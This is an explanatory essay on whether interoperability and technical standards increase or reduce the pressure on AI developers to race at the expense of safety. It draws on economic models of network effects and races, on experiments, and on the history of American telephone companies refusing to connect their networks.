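# How interoperability and technical standards change competitive pressure on AI safety

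## Racing, lock-in and compatibility: the ideas needed

Interoperability is the ability of products from different suppliers to work together or replace one another. Economists mostly call it compatibility, and since at least the 1980s they have studied how it affects prices, market entry and the behavior of established firms. This matters for AI safety because developers that fear losing customers or their lead to a rival have an incentive to move fast and spend less on safety. Common interfaces and rules can weaken or strengthen that incentive.

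A programmer who has written software for OpenAI's models can run it on Google's Gemini models by changing three lines: the access key, the web address and the name of the model, according to *OpenAI compatibility*, Google's page of instructions for developers. This works because Google's servers accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which software uses to send requests to a model and receive answers. Such easy switching could give AI firms more reason to rush, since a customer may leave tomorrow for whichever firm has the better model. It could also give them less reason, since a customer lost this month can come back next month, and a late release loses only the sales in between. Which effect is stronger depends on what a firm gains by being early and how long it keeps that gain.

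### Why safety work can lose to speed

Racing here means developing or releasing AI systems faster, and with less safety work, than a firm would choose if its rivals slowed too. A firm that would keep the same pace whatever its rivals did is not racing, however fast it moves. The benefit of racing is what a firm gains by moving faster than its rivals instead of matching their pace.

Safety work takes staff, computing power and time that a developer could put into its next release, and much of the benefit goes to other people. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, observes that a lab keeps the commercial gain from finishing sooner, while others bear part of the extra danger its haste creates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mainly about a race between states, adds that racing shortens the time left for research on controlling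 AI systems and diverts resources from it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) likened the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. It quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

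There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put participants in pairs and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also brought a larger immediate payoff, but each use raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

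The two researchers had expected people to play Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, and expected a player's general taste for risk to predict the choice. The data supported neither hypothesis. In exploratory analyses, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These patterns are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction would be, because the researchers looked for them only after the planned tests had failed. The setback in the game also fell on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt people who never entered the race. Still, the result fits the worry about competition, because a rival's conduct influenced players more than the size of the danger did.

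Competition does not always work against safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can change the outcome. Customers who want a dependable product may reward the slower firm if they can tell which product is dependable and are free to buy it. Compatibility between products affects how free customers are to make that choice.

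### Network effects and switching costs

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or build for it. Economists distinguish direct from indirect network effects. A telephone has a direct one, because every new subscriber is one more person to call. A computer has an indirect one, because more owners attract more programmers, and each owner gains from the extra software without dealing with the other owners.

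A buyer may choose the worse of two products because more people use it. In a simple example, two messaging services charge the same price. If nobody else used either service, a buyer would value the newcomer's at $50 a year and the established one at $40. Every million users adds $2 a year to the value of either. The newcomer has 3 million users and the established service has 10 million, so they are worth $56 and $60 to the buyer, who chooses the established service.

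| | Newcomer (better) | Established service (more popular) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the service alone | $50 | $40 |
| Value if users can reach only their own network | $56 | $60 |
| Value if users can reach both networks | $76 | $66 |

While the networks are separate, the buyer rationally picks the worse service. Other buyers make the same calculation, so the more popular service grows and its lead widens. This process, by which a market settles on one supplier, is called tipping. If the two services connect, both offer access to 13 million people, and the buyer gains $10 by choosing the better one.

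Suppose the buyer already uses the established service, and moving would cost $12 in time and lost messages. The newcomer is now worth $64 to this buyer, who stays with the established service even though the networks connect. This $12 is a switching cost, meaning the money, time or data a customer loses by changing supplier. Lock-in occurs when switching costs or network effects keep customers with a supplier they would otherwise leave. The two causes need different remedies, because connecting networks does not let customers take their old messages with them.

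Switching costs can remain even when AI models are equally capable. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that a business builds prompts, guardrails and automated workflows for one model and must redo some of that work to use another. Customers can limit their exposure to these costs by multi-homing, which means using several competing suppliers at once. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) explains that interoperability lets a new firm draw on the networks of established ones, so customers can add it without giving anything up. Multi-homing can grow without much switching. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), the share of enterprises using at least three model families rose from 68 to 81 percent in roughly a year, while only 11 percent of teams changed provider.

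### Who wants compatibility

The sums in the table follow a form that Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, gave to a buyer's willingness to pay: *r* + *v*(*y*). Here *r* is what the buyer would pay for the product alone, *y* is the number of people the buyer expects on its network, and *v*(*y*) is the value of their presence. In their model buyers first form expectations about the size of each network. Firms then decide how much to sell, and buyers make their purchases. An equilibrium is an outcome in which the expectations turn out to be right. The price that firm *i* receives is

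*p*ᵢ = *A* + *v*(*y*ᵢ) − *z*,

where *A* is the highest basic willingness to pay among all buyers and *z* is the total sales of all firms. If products are incompatible, *y*ᵢ counts only the firm's own customers. If they are compatible, it counts everybody's.

With full compatibility, the model has one equilibrium, in which all firms sell the same amount. Without it, there can be several, and in some of them a single firm serves the whole market only because buyers expected it to, even if its product is no better. If buyers expect nobody to join a rival's network, *v*(*y*) in the formula is zero for that rival, so it can charge only *A* − *z*. Once the favored firm alone sells *A* units or more, that price is zero or less and the rival stays out.

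Firms therefore disagree about compatibility. In the messaging example, linking the networks adds $20 to the value of the newcomer's service but only $6 to the value of the established one. Katz and Shapiro conclude that firms with large networks or good reputations will tend to oppose compatibility, even where society would gain from it, while firms with small networks or weak reputations will tend to favor it, sometimes even where society would lose from it. However, full compatibility raises total sales in the model, so a large firm may accept a smaller share of the market if the market grows enough.

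When firms disagree about whether to make their products compatible, the outcome depends on whether one firm can do it alone. A joint standard needs the consent of every firm that would adopt it, so any one of them can block it unless the others pay it to agree. But a single firm can build an adapter that makes one firm's product work with another's. Google does something close to this by accepting requests in OpenAI's format.

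The 1985 model covers a single period and leaves out the timing of launches, so it cannot show whether compatibility makes firms hurry. But Katz and Shapiro note that a firm that can't earn anything extra from the size of its network may have no reason to invest in building one, much as an inventor without a patent may have no reason to invent. This suggests that any extra profit from incompatibility also gives a firm more reason to try to be first.

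### Fighting early for customers who will stay

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of this literature, describes two ways for firms to compete. Firms compete in the market when they continually vie for customers who can leave at any time, and for the market when they vie to become the supplier that later customers are locked into.

A simple model of switching costs has two identical firms, one customer and two periods. Suppose serving the customer costs either firm $10 a year, and changing supplier costs the customer $4. In the second year, the firm that already has the customer can charge just under $14, because its rival will not go below $10 and the customer would have to pay $4 to move. Both firms expect this, so in the first year they bid the price down to $6, and the winner takes a $4 loss that it recovers in the second. The customer pays about $20 over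 the two years, the same as if switching were free. But with free switching, the price would be $10 each year, and a firm would gain nothing in the second year from having won the first.

That $4 is the prize for being early, and a firm can pursue it by means other than a low price, such as launching before its rival. Farrell and Klemperer report that competition to pre-empt a rival can make adoption inefficiently fast when a quick start sets off a bandwagon, although other forces can make adoption too slow. They also describe markets in which buyers expect the highest-quality product to win. Firms in these markets compete intensely on quality, and may invest more in it than is good for society, because the winner collects the value of the whole network.

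In *R&D in the Presence of Network Externalities*, Kristiansen (1998) models two rivals that choose when to do their research and whether to make their new products compatible. Network effects can lead them to introduce incompatible products early, which raises research costs, and both firms might gain from waiting. If they agree on a common standard before launch, they enter the market later. This is the closest the older literature comes to claiming that compatibility reduces racing, though the harm in the model is higher research costs rather than an unsafe product.

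Economists disagree about how hard firms compete when their products are incompatible. Farrell and Klemperer explain that incompatibility can make competition fiercer, because buyers try to join the expected winner rather than choose the product that suits them, so a modest advantage can bring in everyone. More often, they judge, incompatibility softens competition and protects the leader. One reason, given in Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), is that firms concentrate on exploiting the customers they have and make little effort to win over their rivals' customers. But when everyone expects one firm to dominate, its rivals gain nothing from ordinary improvements, so their strongest incentive is to attempt a leap large enough to change buyers' minds.

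Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms, especially dominant ones, probably choose incompatibility too often, and they favor cautious public support for compatibility. They are judging prices, variety and efficiency, so they count stronger competition among compatible products as a benefit. It may not be one for AI safety, because stronger competition may mean weekly pressure to release. Compatibility reduces the reward for winning customers early, but it also puts a developer at risk of losing them at any time. The first effect should matter most while a market is still unsettled, and the second once rivals offer products that customers regard as close substitutes.

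Easy switching also affects how closely customers watch their suppliers. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that chooses how much to spend on preventing harm and a business customer that chooses how closely to monitor the product. Evidence of a fault is worth little to a customer that cannot credibly threaten to leave or demand compensation, so a locked-in customer monitors less. The vendor then faces less risk of a penalty and does less to prevent harm. In a worked example with illustrative numbers, the probability of harm is 0.37 under high lock-in and 0.27 when customers can switch easily. The customer monitors because it bears part of the harm, so the freedom to leave gives much weaker protection when the harm would fall mainly on outsiders.

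### Interface standards, safety standards and who sets them

The word "standard" covers two kinds of shared specification that can push a developer in different directions. An interface standard specifies how two systems exchange messages or connect. It changes how easily customers can switch and how easily a newcomer can reach them. A safety standard specifies what a developer must test, control or document, before or after a release, to limit harm. It may leave customers as locked in as before. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is a safety standard. It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, does not address how fast they develop. Some specifications are both, such as an interface that requires each system to check who sent a message.

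Standards also differ in who sets them. A single firm may publish a format that others copy, as Google copied OpenAI's. This is quick, but the format's owner keeps some power over those who depend on it. Farrell and Klemperer mention that a firm can shut rivals out through secrecy, frequent interface changes and intellectual property.

Setting a standard by committee gives the member firms more say but usually takes longer. Klemperer calls the process "painfully slow" when participants want different outcomes. The timing of the agreement also matters. Kretschmer and Muehlfeld (2006), in *Co-Opetition and Prelaunch in Standard-Setting for Developing Technologies*, describe how agreeing on a common standard before launch improves the chance that consumers accept the technology but requires each firm to share the profits. Regibeau and Rockett (1996), in *The timing of product introduction and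 the credibility of compatibility decisions*, show that a firm which favors compatibility at first may prefer incompatibility once one of the products is on sale. A promise to make products compatible later is therefore worth less than an agreement made in advance.

Governments can impose a standard by law, which prevents a dominant firm from blocking it. Farrell and Klemperer think the case for this is best where technical progress is unlikely, as with weights and measures or which side of the road people drive on. Elsewhere, officials may lack the expertise to choose well, and the standard may need to change. Farrell and Klemperer prefer rules that give competitors a right to connect and leave the design to the industry. Kristiansen warns that a policy of standardizing after products have reached the market may give firms a stronger incentive to launch early, even if standardizing is the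 best choice at that point.

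## What compatibility does in models of the AI race

In the older economics of compatibility, a firm that launches too early wastes money, but an AI lab that hurries may also endanger its rivals and the public. Formal models of that problem go back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which showed how the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety. Developers in that model decide once and for all, while models from 2026 describe the timing of a race in more detail. Gan's model is the most useful of these for questions about compatibility because it separates the reward for being early from the other reasons to hurry.

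### When a lab accepts a month's delay

The model covers the period between an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A larger share brings the second system sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab, meaning a disastrous failure or a loss of control over an AI system, destroys the value of every lab.

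Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get the cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so an *H* of about 1.39 means a 75 percent probability. *V* is how much *H* falls if every lab takes one month longer. If *V* is 8 percent, a month's delay lowers *H* by 0.08 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

Whether a lab will accept such a delay depends on four other quantities:

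- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the discount rate, or the proportion of its payoff that a lab loses by receiving it a month later.
- *κ* is the contest sensitivity, which measures how strongly arriving earlier raises a lab's chance of winning. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*.
- *π* is the prize share, the part of the industry's total value that goes only to the winner. If the winner receives a prize Π, and each lab also has a stake *B* that it keeps whether it wins or loses, then *π* = Π/(Π + *NB*).

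Suppose *N* identical labs are tied and one considers taking an extra month. Each lab creates 1/*N* of the industry's danger, so the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by *V*/*N*. The lab is then more likely to survive to collect its payoff, which raises its expected payoff by a fraction of about *V*/*N*.

Against this, the lab loses *r* because its money arrives later. It also becomes less likely to win. In a level race its chance of winning is 1/*N*, and a month's delay lowers that chance by about *κ*(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*). Multiplying this by the prize Π, and dividing by the lab's expected stake of Π/*N* + *B*, gives a proportional loss of *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if

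*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's condition:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The right-hand side is the lab's threshold for accepting a delay. The threshold would be much lower under a rule that slowed all labs equally. No lab would gain or lose ground, and together the labs would bear all the danger, so they would accept a month's delay whenever *V* was at least *r*.

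The baseline has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a contest sensitivity of 0.075 and a prize share of one half. A month's delay reduces a lab's expected stake by 0.25 percent through discounting. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which reduces the stake by another 2.5 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent. Because the lab takes account of only a third of the danger it removes, the delay has to remove three times that much, or about 8.3 percent, to be worthwhile for the lab. Under a rule that applied to all three labs, removing 0.25 percent would be enough.

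### What the numbers can support

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs (baseline) | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest sensitivity halved | 4.5 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Prize share halved | 4.5 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Contest sensitivity doubled | 15.8 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
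| No reward for arriving early | 0.75 | 0.3% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Halving the contest sensitivity has the same effect as halving the prize share, because the formula multiplies the two. But halving the prize share requires a large change in the prize. In the baseline, the prize is three times each lab's other stake, and it would have to shrink to equal that stake.

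These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The discount rate and the prize share are assumptions. Gan then set the contest sensitivity so that the labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The contest accounts for most of the hurdle partly because the other terms add up to only 0.75 percent, and this setting requires the contest to make up the rest.

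The results also depend on how dangerous full speed is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle drops to 1.7 percent a month. Removing the reward for speed then closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 91 percent in the baseline. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, removing the reward for speed closes only a further 20 percent of the gap. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of contest sensitivity reproduces the assumed race, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what pushes labs to hurry than for estimating how much each pressure matters.

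### Keeping the customers won early

None of these race models has a variable for interoperability, so anyone who applies them to interoperability has to infer which of their quantities it would change.

Easier switching could lower the hurdle in either of two ways. It could reduce the prize. In the earlier two-year example, free switching removes the $4 premium, so less of the industry's value goes only to the winner. Easier switching could also make a lead less durable. Gan describes a middle case where finishing early improves a lab's chances but a rival's newer model may still take the first lab's customers, which corresponds to a lower contest sensitivity.

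*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) provides the closest formal support. In its model, two firms can each release a product now or spend a period testing it. If a firm releases early and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives later. The paper lists switching costs as one source of this first-mover advantage.

An example shows how much depends on that share. Suppose that serving the whole market for one period earns $100 million if the product is safe and costs $100 million in liability if it is not. The product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, any flaw affects both firms' products, and testing would find it. A firm that releases first, without testing, and has the market to itself expects to lose $10 million in the first period. It may still release first for the sake of its profits in the second period.

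| Expected profit over both periods | Early firm keeps 90% of customers | Early firm keeps 60% of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Release early while the rival tests | $30.5 million | $17 million |
| Test while the rival also tests | $22.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Release early when the rival does too | $17.5 million | $17.5 million |
| Test while the rival releases early | $4.5 million | $18 million |

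At 90 percent, releasing early is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore release early and earn $17.5 million each, although each would have earned $22.5 million if both had tested. At 60 percent, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The product is equally dangerous in both cases, which differ only in how well the early firm keeps its customers.

When testing is unreliable, a small advantage can instead lead each firm to wait for the other to release its product and reveal whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, judging it by the firms' joint profits. The waiting should worry a regulator less if an accident would greatly harm society, because in most such cases the best outcome in their model is for neither firm to release early.

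Compatibility can make a lead less durable only if the lead depends on customers' difficulty in leaving. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) models when the gap between a leading economy and a following one closes. It tends to close when technology spreads easily or when the leader cannot build up capital quickly. It can widen without limit when wider use of AI teaches the leader how to improve it, when the leader reinvests its earnings in hardware, or when better AI speeds up AI research. Any one of these can be enough, so lasting dominance does not require AI that improves itself.

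The same distinction probably applies to firms. A rival that can easily win customers also gains revenue and experience with users, which should weaken the leader's advantage in both. Easy switching would do much less to reduce the lead of a lab whose unreleased models speed up its own research. Sytsma's RAND model leaves out misuse and loss of control, so it covers how long leads last but not how dangerous they are.

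### When compatibility admits more labs

Compatibility can also bring in competitors. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* cites evidence from platform markets that lower switching costs are associated with higher customer turnover and stronger competition, though it notes that some researchers doubt this always holds. In Gan's baseline, another competitor makes each lab race harder. When the prize is three times each lab's other stake, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four.

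Adding a fourth lab changes both parts of the formula. Discounting contributes 4 × 0.25 percent, or 1 percent. The prize share falls from 1/2 to 3/7 because one more stake does not depend on winning. But each lab has three rivals to take the prize from instead of two, so the contest contributes 0.075 × 3 × 3/7, or about 9.6 percent.

Suppose a common interface brought in this fourth lab and also made leads less durable. To bring the hurdle back to 8.3 percent, the contest sensitivity would have to fall by about a quarter, from 0.075 to about 0.056. A year's head start would then double a lab's odds against a rival instead of multiplying them by 2.5. If the contest sensitivity stayed the same, the prize would have to shrink by more than a third, from 3 to about 1.9 times each lab's other stake. Either change would only cancel the newcomer's effect, so the interface would have to weaken the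 reward for speed even more to reduce racing.

This result depends on Gan's assumption that, at a given pace, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous however many labs it contains. Each newcomer therefore reduces the share of the danger that any one lab takes into account. In an alternative version, each lab brings a fixed amount of danger, and adding a fourth lab lowers the hurdle slightly, from 8.3 to about 8.0 percent. Total risk still rises with each added lab in all the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because the newcomer brings danger of its own.

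Each newcomer in the model also has as much computing power as the existing labs. A shared interface gives a new firm access to customers but not to data centers. Many of the firms it helps may sell smaller or cheaper AI models and never compete for the lead, in which case *N* does not change.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which more firms divide a fixed pool of resources. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) Each firm splits its resources between speed and safety, and as the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed. This model fits better if interoperability spreads the same computing power and talent over more labs. The two models differ on where a newcomer's resources come from, but in both, more frontier labs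 mean more danger.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when the number of competitors is below the same cutoff, they can also make it safer, because firms put part of the money into safety. An interface that splits a concentrated industry among more firms could remove that benefit.

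### Sales that a late lab loses now

For a study of compatibility, the most serious omission in Gan's model is current revenue. Labs in the baseline use 45 percent of their computing power to serve customers, but their payoffs do not include the income. A lab that falls behind therefore loses nothing until the end of the race. Real labs may lose sales at once, and a common interface could increase those losses by letting customers switch to whichever model is currently best.

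Adding lost sales to the formula raises the hurdle. Suppose a lab that takes a month longer than its rivals loses current sales worth 0.5 percent of its total stake. With three labs, the hurdle rises by three times that amount, or 1.5 percentage points, because the lab bears the whole loss but counts only a third of the danger it avoids. This increase would cancel the benefit of reducing the contest sensitivity by a fifth.

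Easy switching could even raise the contest sensitivity. If the lab with the most customers at the finish becomes the leader, and customers move immediately to the best model, a short lead may win more of them than it would if switching were hard. But being ahead at the finish is worth less if customers can leave the winner just as easily afterward.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, do include the income that firms earn during the race. They ask when two firms will slow down without government intervention. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. If the leading firm's capability moves ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate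 *β* with its rival's.

The outcome depends on how dangerous a race would be for the firms. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this danger in one number, the effective hazard. Pacing means the firms advance no faster than safety does.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain | Range if *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent pacing | Below 0.5 |
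| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not constant racing | Above 1 |

At low hazard, a firm does better by racing than by pacing with its rival, so an agreement to pace would break down. At moderate hazard, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to race, because it would give up its lead for only a short period of safety. At high hazard, a leader gains from slowing for a while even if its rival never stops. Pacing also requires that safety not be too far behind, because a leader that has already moved far beyond it will keep racing.

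Compatibility makes switching easier, which would plausibly raise both *α* and *β*, since an improvement would attract more customers and a rival's improvement would take more away. Suppose each rises by 0.5 in the example. Their difference is still 1, so the lower cutoff stays at 0.5, but the upper one rises from 1 to 1.25. If the effective hazard is 1.1, constant racing becomes possible, which it was not before. The firms could still pace, but now only if each expected the other to do so.

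It is harder for labs to trust each other when they can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that, unless the hazard is high, a longer delay between developing a model and releasing it makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Compatibility between released products gives rivals no information about a lab's unreleased models.

### Why a shared interface is not shared research

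Gan identifies one arrangement besides a common rule that would slow labs to the coordinated pace, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. All labs would then work from the same knowledge. Extra research by one lab would help its rivals as much as itself, so no lab could get ahead and the contest would disappear.

Publication would also make each lab take account of all the danger it creates. With three labs, a change in one lab's contribution to the shared research has a third of the effect on both the arrival date and the hazard that the same change by all three would have. Because the benefit of speed and the danger shrink in the same proportion, the lab compares *V* with *r*, as the labs would under a common rule, and its hurdle is 0.25 percent a month.

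An interface standard lets customers move between firms' models, as when Google accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but neither firm learns how the other trained its models. A lab that makes a breakthrough still has it to itself, and the common format may help it sell the result faster. Even if compatibility removed all the reward for arriving early, each of three labs would still ignore two-thirds of the danger it created. The hurdle would be 0.75 percent a month, and the probability of catastrophe in the baseline would be 12 percent instead of 6.

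Gan acknowledges that real publication would also fall short of the ideal. A lab that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use published findings too.

### People in a simulated race

These models assume that labs calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simplified race where they choose between Safe development and faster Unsafe development. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and 340 completed the experiment.

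In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A winning or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Losers kept the points they had earned.

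Under these rules, it often made sense to copy the other player. In a nine-round race, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player whose rival always chose Safe could expect 59 points from always choosing Safe and about 49 from always choosing Unsafe. If the rival always chose Unsafe, the player could expect about 5 points from always choosing Safe and about 27 from always choosing Unsafe.

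Players tended to copy their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onward. Among players who had just chosen Safe and held an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind led to unsafe choices is weaker, although the paper's title puts it first. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result was only just statistically significant when the analysis controlled for players' first choices (*p* = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (*p* = 0.113). It also did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe. If their opponent had chosen Safe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose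 Unsafe again. These associations do not establish that being behind caused the choices.

Every pair competed for the same prize under the same rules for winning, so the experiment cannot show whether people would take fewer risks if the prize were smaller or a lead were easier to reverse. It also did not vary the number of competitors. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied that number in a version of the game played by AI models in groups of two to five. Adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recall the rules but made mistakes about the state of the race or the expected payoffs, so their choices are a poor guide to how companies would respond to a new competitor.

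## American telephone companies that refused to connect, 1894 to the 1920s

For about thirty years, many American cities had two telephone companies that refused to connect their networks, so customers of one could not call customers of the other. The companies raced to sign up subscribers, and the race ended in a monopoly. Mueller (1997) reconstructs this history in *Universal Service*, largely from the archives of AT&T, which came to head the Bell group.

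### Two networks in one city

Until Alexander Graham Bell's basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894, the Bell companies used them to shut down competitors. In Utica, New York, a rival exchange (a local network with its own switchboard) gained 300 subscribers within months of its founding in 1884, but a patent suit closed it. Bell charged its local companies $14 a year for each telephone, which cost about $4 to make, and built networks mainly for businesses in large cities. In 1895 the 346 largest cities had 27 percent of the country's people and 83 percent of Bell's subscribers.

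More than a thousand independent companies opened between 1894 and 1898. The most successful began in small towns that Bell had neglected and later moved into the cities. Mueller compiled the following figures, some of which are estimates.

| Year | Telephones on Bell's network | Telephones on separate networks | Share on separate networks | Cities of 5,000 or more with rival exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
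| 1894 (January) | 266,000 | 15,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 1897 | 415,000 | 100,000 | 19% | 23% |
| 1902 | 1,401,000 | 970,000 | 41% | 55% |
| 1904 | 2,399,000 | 1,348,000 | 36% | 60% |
| 1907 | 3,958,000 | 2,280,000 | 37% | 57% |

The total number of telephones grew 22-fold in 14 years. Bell's column includes the telephones of independent companies that had agreed to connect with it. Without them, Bell had about 3.1 million telephones at the end of 1907, and the independents together had about the same number.

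The average monthly rate for local service fell by more than half between 1894 and 1900 as the networks grew. In Indianapolis, a business paid Bell $72 a year in 1898 and could call 2,286 other subscribers. The independents said that after a competitor arrived, a business could subscribe to both companies for $94 and reach 21,000.

Many businesses rented two telephones. In Louisville, Kentucky, 18 percent of subscribers used both companies in 1910. The share was 86 percent among banks, 25 percent among groceries and 9 percent among households. The other subscribers had only one network. The Hotel Oregon in Portland had an independent company's telephones in its 400 rooms, so guests who wanted to call a Bell subscriber had to walk to the lobby or a hallway.

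### Why both sides refused

In the 1890s, Bell told its local companies not to connect with competitors. J. W. Gleed, a Bell manager, later explained why with an example in which each customer of a small company could call 1,000 people and each Bell customer could call 6,000. If the companies connected, everyone could call about 7,000. The small company's service would reach seven times as many people, at no expense to the company, while Bell's would reach only a sixth more.

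This is the conflict that Katz and Shapiro's model predicts between large and small networks. But most organized independents opposed connection too. When a company in Norwalk, Ohio, began legal action in 1896 to make Bell connect with it, the state's other independents persuaded it to stop. The independents had exchanges in 75 small towns, while Bell had only 31 in Ohio towns with fewer than 10,000 people. They did not want Bell's customers to be able to call their towns without joining an independent network. Bell and the independents each had the larger network in some places, and both thought they could win.

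### Whether the refusal made companies hurry

Mueller (1993) had already argued in *Universal service in telephone history* that the refusal to connect drove both networks to expand. The later book explains that this happened because the first company to wire a town gained subscribers whom its rival's customers could not call. If the networks had connected, both companies could have offered calls to that town, and neither would have needed to reach it first.

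An early lead could also last. In Fort Wayne, Indiana, the independent exchange had most of the city's subscribers by 1898. Bell later gained access to many surrounding towns but did not win the city back.

Bell's managers described the pressure to build. A Bell representative in the Southwest said in 1909 that the company had spent ten years "building exchanges and toll lines that we ought not to have constructed," except to make its service more valuable than its rival's. (Toll lines carried calls between towns.) The president of Rocky Mountain Bell reported that small exchanges in Utah were unprofitable but had helped to defeat a competitor. Between 1894 and 1907, Bell's local companies opened about 3,500 exchanges in places with fewer than 10,000 people, three times as many as in the previous 17 years.

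Other causes could explain much of the growth. When the patents ended, makers of cheaper equipment entered the market along with rival networks. Competition from these manufacturers pushed Bell's annual fee for each telephone down from $11.48 in 1893 to $2.18 in 1899, and this drop accounted for 42 percent of the fall in costs per subscriber.

Rural demand had also gone unmet for years. By 1902 farmers and rural cooperatives were running nearly 6,000 small systems of their own. Mueller estimates that perhaps half of the rural lines had no stake in the fight with Bell, although the fight helped farmers get good terms for connecting to a larger network. One Bell company charged them only $2 a year.

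Lower prices could attract customers even where no rival network existed. In New York City, which never had a competing exchange, Bell began charging by use in 1894, which reduced the cost for most customers. The number of subscribers rose from 9,000 to 21,000 in four years. The threat of competition may still have encouraged the price cut.

AT&T compared 27 cities that had competing telephone companies with 12 that did not. In 1909 it found 11.2 telephones per 100 people in the competitive cities and 8.2 in the others. Its comptroller attributed part of the difference to lower prices, and competitors may also have chosen cities where demand was already strong. More importantly, the study compared competition with monopoly, so it did not isolate the effect of refusing to connect. That would have required cities where rival companies did connect, and there were very few.

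The case that refusing to connect increased the benefit of racing therefore depends mainly on what managers wrote and did. Their records are good evidence that Bell built some exchanges and lines that it would otherwise have built later or not at all. They do not show how much of the 22-fold growth came from the refusal.

### Bell connects with some of its rivals

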